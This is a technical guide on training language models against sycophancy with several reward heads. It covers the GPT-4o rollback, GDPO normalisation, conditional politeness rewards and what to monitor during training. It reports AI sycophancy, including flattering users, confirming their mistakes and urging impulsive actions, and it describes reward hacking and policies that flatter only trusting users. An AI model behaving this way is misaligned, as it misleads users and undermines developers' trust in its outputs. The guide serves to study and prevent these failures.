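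Still, the result suggests that developers shouldn't rely on a low politeness weight to prevent sycophancy. A neutral reply that confirms a user's mistake may be more convincing than a gushing one, so the sycophancy penalty should stay just as large when the developer asks for a drier tone.

### Deciding first and rephrasing afterwards

Some of the conflict may arise because a model decides what to say and how to say it at the same time. Isley and colleagues gave models two versions of the same Reddit conflicts, one in the poster's own words and one as a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 meant the change of perspective didn't systematically affect the verdict, and a higher score meant the model was more lenient towards the poster when it read the poster's version.

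| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Prompt to acknowledge the user's perspective | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Reply first, then rephrase it to do so | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Asking for a more considerate tone made both models side with the poster more often. When they wrote their verdict first and rephrased it afterwards, their replies became much more considerate with almost no change in judgement.

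In a separate experiment, 200 participants rated considerate rewrites of human comments 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale than the originals, although both versions said the poster was in the wrong. Rewriting model-written replies, which were already fairly considerate, raised ratings by only 0.13 points.

Pushing only for accuracy also has a drawback. *FIGS* (2026) tested chatbots in 390 scenarios that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved validation. A prompt that stressed facts reduced sycophancy in every model, but it also led to more failures to validate users who deserved it, and about half of these failures were severe. Setting the politeness weight to zero could have a similar effect.

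### Telling a real conflict from an artefact

The rephrasing method takes little effort and can test a trade-off found in a best-of-N sweep. The developer takes the most faithful reply to each prompt, has a language model rephrase it courteously, checks that every claim is unchanged, adds the new reply to the pool and repeats the sweep. If the trade-off disappears, the original pool lacked courteous corrections. If it remains, people should compare the rephrased replies with the originals. If they find the rephrased replies more courteous but the politeness head doesn't score them higher, the problem is in the head.

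Testing whether training itself creates a conflict takes more work:

1. Have one language model write each training reply in three versions that make the same claims: neutral, courteous, and warm with validation of the user's feelings. Include many corrections of mistaken users.
2. Fine-tune the same starting model separately on each version, with identical settings and several random seeds.
3. Test the resulting models with users who are right, users who are wrong and users who state no belief.
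4. Rewrite all the answers in a neutral tone before grading them, so that the grader can't mistake tone for content, and have people check a sample of the rewrites.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three versions raise errors equally | Fine-tuning or a mismatch between the training data and the test |
| Only the warm version raises errors | Validation and closeness, not courtesy |
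| The courteous version raises errors more than the neutral one | A real conflict in this model |
| Sycophancy scores rise but the graded claims stay the same | A head or judge that mistakes tone for agreement |

Ibrahim and colleagues compared warm and cold rewrites, and Shi and colleagues added the original replies, but neither group trained a model on replies that were consistently courteous without validating the user, which is the comparison needed to set a politeness weight. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 20% to 25% would require about 1,100 questions per model, or fewer if the analysis compares answers question by question. If courtesy alone does raise errors, the developer should limit the politeness weight for that model, or keep the weight and leave courtesy to a separate rephrasing step.

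## Training a language model on the combined score

Unlike best-of-N, reinforcement learning changes how often the policy produces each kind of reply, so it can make a rare scoring error common.

Suppose the heads overrate one odd kind of reply by a full point, and the starting model writes it once in 10,000 replies. A pool of 16 replies contains one about 0.16% of the time, so the error almost never affects selection. Under the ideal training described in the first section, with a drift penalty of β = 0.1, the extra point multiplies the odds of that kind of reply by e^10, or about 22,000, so it makes up 69% of what the policy writes. Real training can reinforce such a reply only after sampling one, but a step with 16 replies to each of 512 prompts will include at least one more than half the time.

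Training tends to improve the easiest quality first. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with rewards for correct mathematics and short replies, the length reward was close to its maximum after about 100 steps, while the correctness reward had fallen.

Part of the reason is probably that some kinds of reply are rarely sampled. Methods of this kind sample a group of replies to each prompt and reinforce those that score above the group's average, so the model learns only from differences within a group. If 2% of replies are courteous corrections, 72% of groups of 16 contain none, whereas if half the replies are already polite, nearly every group contains both polite and impolite replies to compare.

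### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Adding a new reward can also upset the balance among the existing ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened with the GPT-4o update that the company rolled back. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the replies, and the weights on these signals shape the model's behaviour.

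The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that clicks can favour agreeable replies. It didn't publish the reward weights.

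A signal can lose influence without anyone lowering its weight. In an invented example, the primary signal scores a correction 1 point above an agreement, and the click signal scores the agreement 1.5 points above the correction. Adding the click signal with a weight of 0.8 puts the agreement ahead by 0.2 points. With β = 0.1, the best policy goes from favouring the correction by 22,000 to 1 to favouring the agreement by about 7 to 1.

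Adding a new signal can weaken an existing one even if the new signal doesn't favour agreement. Many training methods divide the total reward by its standard deviation. If two signals are independent and vary equally, adding the second makes the total's standard deviation 1.41 times as large, so the first keeps only 71% of its former influence.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Several checks had come before the launch:

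| Check | Result | Why it didn't stop the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the model | It measured clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Sycophancy wasn't an explicit item, and OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

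The user trial relied partly on the same kind of clicks as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing their bias. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later post, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when user trials look good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

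A developer can also screen a signal before adding it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote a prompt for rating, with a language model and on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely a value is to make a policy more sycophantic if a judge overweights it. Its questions include whether the value would reward emotional validation over honest assessment, whether it would penalise appropriate correction, and whether a reply could satisfy it without being sycophantic. A signal such as "users clicked thumbs-up" would presumably get a high rating. The check takes seconds, though the rating is only a model's opinion.

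### Sycophancy scores in production

OpenAI trained its next major model, GPT-5, directly against sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, then used that score as a reward signal. The company explains that system prompts are easy to change but have less effect than training.

| Model | Sycophancy in offline tests | Sycophancy in live traffic, compared with GPT-4o |
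|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main | 0.052 | 69% lower for free users, 75% lower for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking | 0.040 | Not reported |

These are large reductions, and the live figures matter more because a policy can learn the style of a fixed test. The share of factual claims with errors was also 26% lower in gpt-5-main than in GPT-4o, so the model didn't become less accurate overall as its sycophancy fell. But the two models differ in many ways besides this reward. The card doesn't give the weight of the sycophancy score. It also doesn't report how often the models accept users' correct beliefs, so some of the reduction could come from needless disagreement.

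Users soon found the new model too formal, so OpenAI released the friendlier update described in the previous section. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a forum post that quotes the announcement, a user complained that "Great question!" had begun to appear in replies. One complaint proves little, but a developer who raises the sycophancy penalty should expect to revisit politeness soon afterwards.

The safety chapter of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy, and neither does the card for the August update of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The August card instead reports on emotional reliance, a related risk in which users come to depend on the chatbot. OpenAI may still train on a sycophancy score, but these cards don't show whether the gains of 2025 have lasted.

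### How GDPO keeps the rewards apart

Training on several scores raises a technical problem that best-of-N doesn't have. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, adds up each reply's rewards and then computes its advantage:

advantage = (reply's total − group's average total) / standard deviation of the group's totals

A positive advantage makes the reply more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Because the method divides by the spread of the totals, it can discard information about how much better one reply was. For example, if two replies are each scored 0 or 1 on two qualities and their totals are 0 and 1, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.71, and the advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the totals are 0 and 2, the average and the standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. A reply that succeeded on both qualities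 therefore gets no more reinforcement than one that succeeded on only one.

GDPO, which Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA published in January 2026, changes the order of the steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's average and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's combination weight and add them up.
3. Subtract the average of these sums over the whole batch and divide by their standard deviation, so that adding more rewards doesn't make the updates larger.

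With equal weights, the first two steps still turn totals of 0 and 1 into −0.71 and +0.71, because the replies differ in only one reward. Totals of 0 and 2 become −1.41 and +1.41.

Leaving out the division in GRPO would also separate these two cases, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. But when the researchers tried this on a task with one reward for correct tool calls and another for correct format, the model never learned the format.

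GDPO doesn't resolve conflicts between qualities, so the developer still has to decide which quality counts for more. Suppose three replies have rewards of 1, 1 and 0 on one quality and 0, 0 and 1 on another. The paper offers this as a case that GDPO can distinguish and GRPO can't, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so every advantage is zero.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two other problems with summing first. The reward with the largest scale dominates the total. When two rewards move in opposite directions, the totals barely differ, so dividing by their spread magnifies noise. For example, a reply that scores 2 for faithfulness and 0 for politeness has a total only 0.01 higher than one that scores 0 and 1.99, but GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71.

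The three replies from the weighted-sum example illustrate the first problem. Their faithfulness scores were 1.5 for the blunt correction, 0.5 for the hedge and −2 for the warm agreement. Suppose the developer forgot to rescale politeness, so the gaps between the replies' politeness scores are 3.5 times too large.

| Reply | Advantage when summing first | Advantage when normalising first |
|---|---|---|
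| Blunt correction | −1.01 | 0.82 |
| Vague hedge | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Warm agreement | 0.99 | −1.12 |

Summing first trains the policy to confirm the wrong figure, and normalising first trains it to correct the user. (The right-hand column leaves out the batch step, which would change the numbers but not which reply comes out ahead.)

With trained heads, GDPO can turn meaningless differences between equally courteous replies into large ones, as can any method that divides by the spread of scores within a prompt. A tiny constant in the denominator handles a reward that is identical for every reply, such as a format check that all of them pass, but it doesn't help when a politeness head's scores differ by 0.01 because of noise. A sensible precaution, which these papers don't test, is to divide by the group's standard deviation or a fixed fraction of the head's typical gap, whichever is larger.

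### Results with GDPO

On the tool-calling task, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO had an average accuracy of 32.8% over five runs, compared with 30.2% with GRPO. It formatted 80.7% of its replies correctly, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. The mathematics experiment is more relevant to a trade-off, because hard problems are difficult to solve within 4,000 tokens. The table shows results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

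| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Overlong replies: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 29.8 / 23.1 / 29.4 | 91.5 / 10.8 / 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 55.4 / 50.2 / 53.1 | 85.6 / 2.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 63.7 / 54.6 / 56.9 | 71.3 / 2.5 / 0.1 |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures every time, but no trained model matched the accuracy of its untrained version, so the easy reward still lowered accuracy. That year's AIME has only 30 problems, so gaps of 2 or 3 points may be partly due to chance, and on easier tests GRPO was sometimes slightly ahead. With three rewards for programming (passing tests, staying short and running without errors), programs from the two methods passed about the same number of tests, but GDPO's were less likely to be too long or to produce errors.

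Most of those rewards were simple checks, but heads give continuous scores. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) applied the same normalisation to three continuous rewards for image captions: correctness, coverage of a reference caption, and language quality. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on three public tests.

| Training | DCScore (correct and complete) | CaptionQA (useful for answering questions) | CapArena (preferred by a judge) |
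|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 |
| Sum first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 |
| Normalise first | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 |

Summing the rewards first made the model worse than it was before training. A language model judge gave the rewards, so this experiment doesn't test trained heads, but it is the closest of these experiments to a three-head reward.

*Arena-T2I Hard* combined a Bradley–Terry preference reward with a faithfulness checklist for generated images. Training on either reward alone made the other quality worse. Training on both with GDPO raised the preference score by 3.5% and faithfulness by 10.5%, compared with 6.8% from training on faithfulness alone. Adding a politeness reward might therefore not reduce faithfulness, though generating images is very different from writing corrections.

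GDPO still spreads each reward evenly over the whole reply. If "Thanks for checking, it was 21%" is polite but wrong, the wrong figure receives some of the credit for the thanks. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. The policy processes its own reply twice, with and without the information that the reward's checker uses, and the tokens whose predicted probabilities change most get most of the credit. On database queries, tool calls and instructions with several constraints, this method learned faster and performed better than those it was compared with. A politeness head uses no such information, so the method doesn't transfer to it directly.

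### Paying for politeness only when the reply is faithful

Even with separate normalisation, weights may fail to protect the harder objective. Liu and colleagues found that cutting the weight on length by up to half had little effect. The AIME results clearly changed only when that weight was cut to 0.25, a quarter of the weight on correctness.

Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this condition, GDPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it scored before training. GRPO with the same condition reached only 53.3%, and 29.2% of its replies were too long, compared with 12.3% for GDPO. The condition therefore seems to need GDPO's separate normalisation to be fully effective.

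Applying this to politeness is an inference, because the experiment used exact checks on mathematics. The rule would be

paid politeness = σ(politeness gap) if faithfulness ≥ t, otherwise 0

The sigmoid keeps a blunt but faithful reply from scoring lower than an unfaithful one. The developer has to apply the condition before normalising, because after normalising a score of 0 means average politeness instead of none. The table shows advantages for the same three replies, with politeness restored to its proper scale.

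| Reply | No condition | Threshold t = 0 | Threshold t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt correction | 0.82 | 1.51 | 2.94 |
| Vague hedge | 0.30 | 1.48 | −0.20 |
| Warm agreement | −1.12 | −2.99 | −2.73 |

Both thresholds push the warm agreement down much further. But with the lower one, the hedge passes, receives the politeness reward and scores nearly as high as the blunt correction, so the policy would learn to hedge. The higher threshold prevents this. A courteous correction, if the group contains one, also passes and scores higher than the blunt one.

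Making the politeness reward conditional on the faithfulness score carries a risk that the mathematics experiment didn't have. A program can check the answer to a sum, but a faithfulness head makes mistakes, and the condition increases the reward for exploiting them. A reply that the head wrongly scores as faithful gains the politeness reward as well as the faithfulness reward. Occasionally checking replies against the source, claim by claim, during training would show whether those scoring just above the threshold are faithful enough to pass.

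### Five reward terms against sycophancy

Mohsin and colleagues designed the most detailed published reward of this kind for sycophancy. They treat sycophancy as two faults, giving in to pressure and ignoring the evidence the model has been given. Their training data makes it possible to tell the two apart.

For each of 800 questions in mathematics, physics, politics and general opinion, a language model wrote two opposing opinions and a passage of evidence for each. One question was whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The first passage cites a Finnish trial in which employment did not fall, and the second cites a study that found a fall in labour supply. The researchers then collected a baseline answer for each passage without pressure from the user, and kept the question only if the two baselines contradicted each other.

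The prompts also vary how much the user pressures the model to agree. The user asserts the first opinion as a student, as an economist, or as a Nobel laureate who adds "Surely you agree?" Combining these three levels of pressure with two passages gives six prompts per question. The hardest are those in which the laureate contradicts the evidence.

The terms come from an entailment model rather than trained heads. This small network estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It compares each reply with the stored baseline for the same evidence.

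| Term | What it measures | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure resistance | 1 minus the probability that the reply contradicts the baseline | Changing the answer under pressure |
| Context fidelity | Probability that the baseline implies the reply | Ignoring the evidence |
| Position consistency | Probability of implication minus probability of contradiction, only when the evidence opposes the user | Staying neutral instead of taking the position that the evidence supports |
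| Agreement penalty (subtracted) | Hedging, plus the probability that the user's opinion implies the reply | Vague or automatic agreement |
| Factual correctness | Same formula as context fidelity, only for mathematics and physics | Factual errors |

The total is a weighted sum. On opinion questions, which have no correctness term, pressure resistance takes over its weight.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on the baseline answers, then trained it with GRPO, using four replies per prompt. The first phase made Llama 3.1 8B much worse under pressure. On factual questions with a laureate, the share of replies that kept the baseline's position fell from 95.3% to 80.9%, before the second phase raised it to 97.1%. Copying good answers to neutral questions evidently doesn't teach a model to keep those answers under pressure. Still, skipping the first phase made the final results worse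 on all four of the study's measures.

The ablation trained Llama 3.1 8B with one reward term removed at a time. Removing the pressure resistance term raised the drift between replies under low and high pressure from 0.031 to 0.155. The difference between replies to opposing evidence fell from 0.421 to 0.243 without the position consistency term. The other three ablations, covered in the section on choosing weights, also mainly affected the measure that matched the missing term. This suggests a developer can find the term responsible for a fault, though the same entailment model produced both the rewards and the measures.

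There are other reasons to be cautious about those measures. The study treats a higher score for faithfulness to context as better, but in its validation a set of invented, completely sycophantic replies scored 0.748 on faithfulness and a resistant set scored 0.001. Llama 3.1's four results after training are also the same to the last digit for factual questions as for opinion questions, which looks like a copying error.

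The outside test is better evidence. SycophancyEval uses forms of pressure that the training data did not contain, with 200 prompts for each.

| Form of pressure | Change across five models |
|---|---|
| The user suggests a wrong answer | 15.9 to 16.9 points less sycophancy |
| The user asks "Are you sure?" | 0 to 4.3 points less |
| The user claims to have written the text under review | 2.3 to 6.7 points less |

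The margin of error on the first row is about 9 points for a single model, so the improvement is real, but the trained models still followed the wrong suggestion in 53% to 64% of cases. The trained policy differed from the original mostly at the reply's first token, and the difference grew with the pressure, so the opening words may largely decide whether a model gives in.

Training on arguments from authority reduced only some kinds of sycophancy. On *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark of social sycophancy, validation and indirectness improved by 11 to 18 points, but accepted framing and moral sycophancy did not improve. Mohsin and colleagues explain that the last two require a model to challenge a premise, which their training does not reward. Only validation and indirectness overlap with courtesy, so some of the gain may just mean that the models became more curt. When users stressed how much they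 had invested in an opinion, the trained Llama 3.1 did no better than the original.

Someone building a reward model with three heads can use the dataset without the entailment model. The prompts with opposing evidence feature equal numbers of users who are right and users who are wrong, which is the balance required to train a sycophancy head.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) avoids the need for labels or stored baselines by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research. The model writes a group of replies, each containing an answer and a prediction of the other replies' answers. An answer gets a higher score if it is more common than the group predicted. This reduced sycophancy, but rewarding the predictions alone worked nearly as well, and the study doesn't establish why. The reward also reinforces the model's existing beliefs, so it would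 preserve mistaken ones.

### What to monitor during training

Training raises the average combined score whether or not the replies improve, so this average is the least informative number to watch. At regular intervals, the developer should sample replies to a fixed set of prompts and record several other measures.

| What to record | Warning sign | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Each head's average score, and its spread within groups | One score rises while another falls, or a spread shrinks to almost nothing | An easy quality is dominating, or normalisation is magnifying noise |
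| Ratings from people or models that played no part in the reward | They fall while the heads' scores rise | Reward hacking |
| Reply length, both average and extreme | Sudden shortening or steady growth | The policy is avoiding claims or padding its replies |
| False beliefs that replies leave uncorrected without endorsing them | The share rises | Hedging |
| True beliefs that replies accept | The share falls | Needless disagreement |
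| Drift from the starting model | A sudden jump | Training is collapsing |

Reply length is worth tracking separately because it can rise or fall during training. In an early version of the training by Mohsin and colleagues, the policy learned to give very short hedges of under 60 tokens, which all earned similar rewards. The differences within groups vanished, and the drift rose to 0.74. The researchers fixed this with the fine-tuning phase, a stronger drift penalty and a rule that gave no reward to replies of under 60 words.

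Ye and colleagues saw captions become both shorter and longer in one project. When they removed the limits on length, the average caption length fell from 131 to 81, apparently because short captions contain fewer mistakes. When they removed the reward for language quality, and with it the limits, which worked through that reward, the average rose to 375. They solved this by giving the language reward only when a caption was between half and twice the length of the reference. An upper limit alone didn't work. A faithfulness head that ignores omissions can cause the same shortening, so a three-head system probably needs a lower limit too.

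Averages can hide early signs of training problems. In Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiment, GRPO's length reward stayed almost perfect throughout, but after about 400 steps the longest reply in each batch began to grow sharply and correctness started to fall.

Outside judges can also favor longer replies. OpenAI corrects for this in its health tests by subtracting a set number of points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. On HealthBench the deduction is 2.99 points, so a reply of 3,000 characters loses about 6. A developer can estimate a similar correction by having one model answer the same prompts at several lengths.

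A policy may also learn to flatter only some users. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) sets up a test in which trusting users reward agreement and sceptical users reward quality. The true reward always measures quality, reduced by a factor that grows harsher as replies become more agreeable. A policy could do well on this by working out which kind of user it has. The developer should therefore report results separately for confident, doubtful, expert and novice users, because an average over all of them could stay flat while one group gets much worse answers. (Like any penalty on agreement, the harsher factor suits only users who are wrong.)

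### When to stop

This invented training run shows why the combined score isn't enough to judge the result. The separate measures use 250 prompts containing false beliefs and 250 containing true ones.

| Step | Combined score | Every claim supported | Courteous | False beliefs confirmed | True beliefs accepted | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 82% | 80% | 24% | 93% | 110 |
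| 100 | 0.6 | 79% | 91% | 25% | 94% | 118 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 87% | 92% | 14% | 92% | 121 |
| 300 | 1.3 | 90% | 92% | 7% | 91% | 124 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 90% | 92% | 5% | 84% | 139 |
| 500 | 1.7 | 86% | 90% | 4% | 71% | 176 |

If politeness has improved but faithfulness has slipped by step 100, stopping the run would be a mistake because the drop may be temporary. Correctness recovered after a similar dip in the GDPO experiments, and sycophancy rose temporarily in the Bayesian Truth Serum study. It makes more sense to start judging the run once the easiest reward has levelled off.

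The best checkpoint is at step 300. By step 400, the policy confirms false beliefs 2 points less often, which is well within the margin of error. Its acceptance of true beliefs has fallen by 7 points, slightly more than the margin of about 6. By step 500, the policy disagrees with users who are right, pads its replies and makes more unsupported claims, yet its combined score is the highest of the run.

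A workable rule is to set limits before training, such as confirming at most 10% of false beliefs and accepting at least 90% of true ones, and to save a checkpoint at every evaluation. The developer stops training when an outside measure has worsened by more than its margin in two evaluations in a row, then keeps the best earlier checkpoint that meets every limit. As with a weight sweep, the developer should check the choice on a fresh set of prompts.

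If no checkpoint meets the limits, more training on the same reward is unlikely to help. The developer should find out which head is overrating the policy's new replies, have raters label pairs of those replies, and retrain that head before restarting training. The sycophancy penalty may also need recalculating, because the smallest sufficient penalty depends on the starting model and on how strongly training optimises the reward.

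Offline results don't always match what happens with real users. OpenAI found that its August 2026 model did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but online tests showed no increase in bad replies. It planned to investigate the difference. With GPT-4o, the numbers looked good, but a few testers felt that something was off. It is therefore worth having people who can recognize sycophancy do a last round of open-ended conversations with the model, provided that their objections can stop the release.
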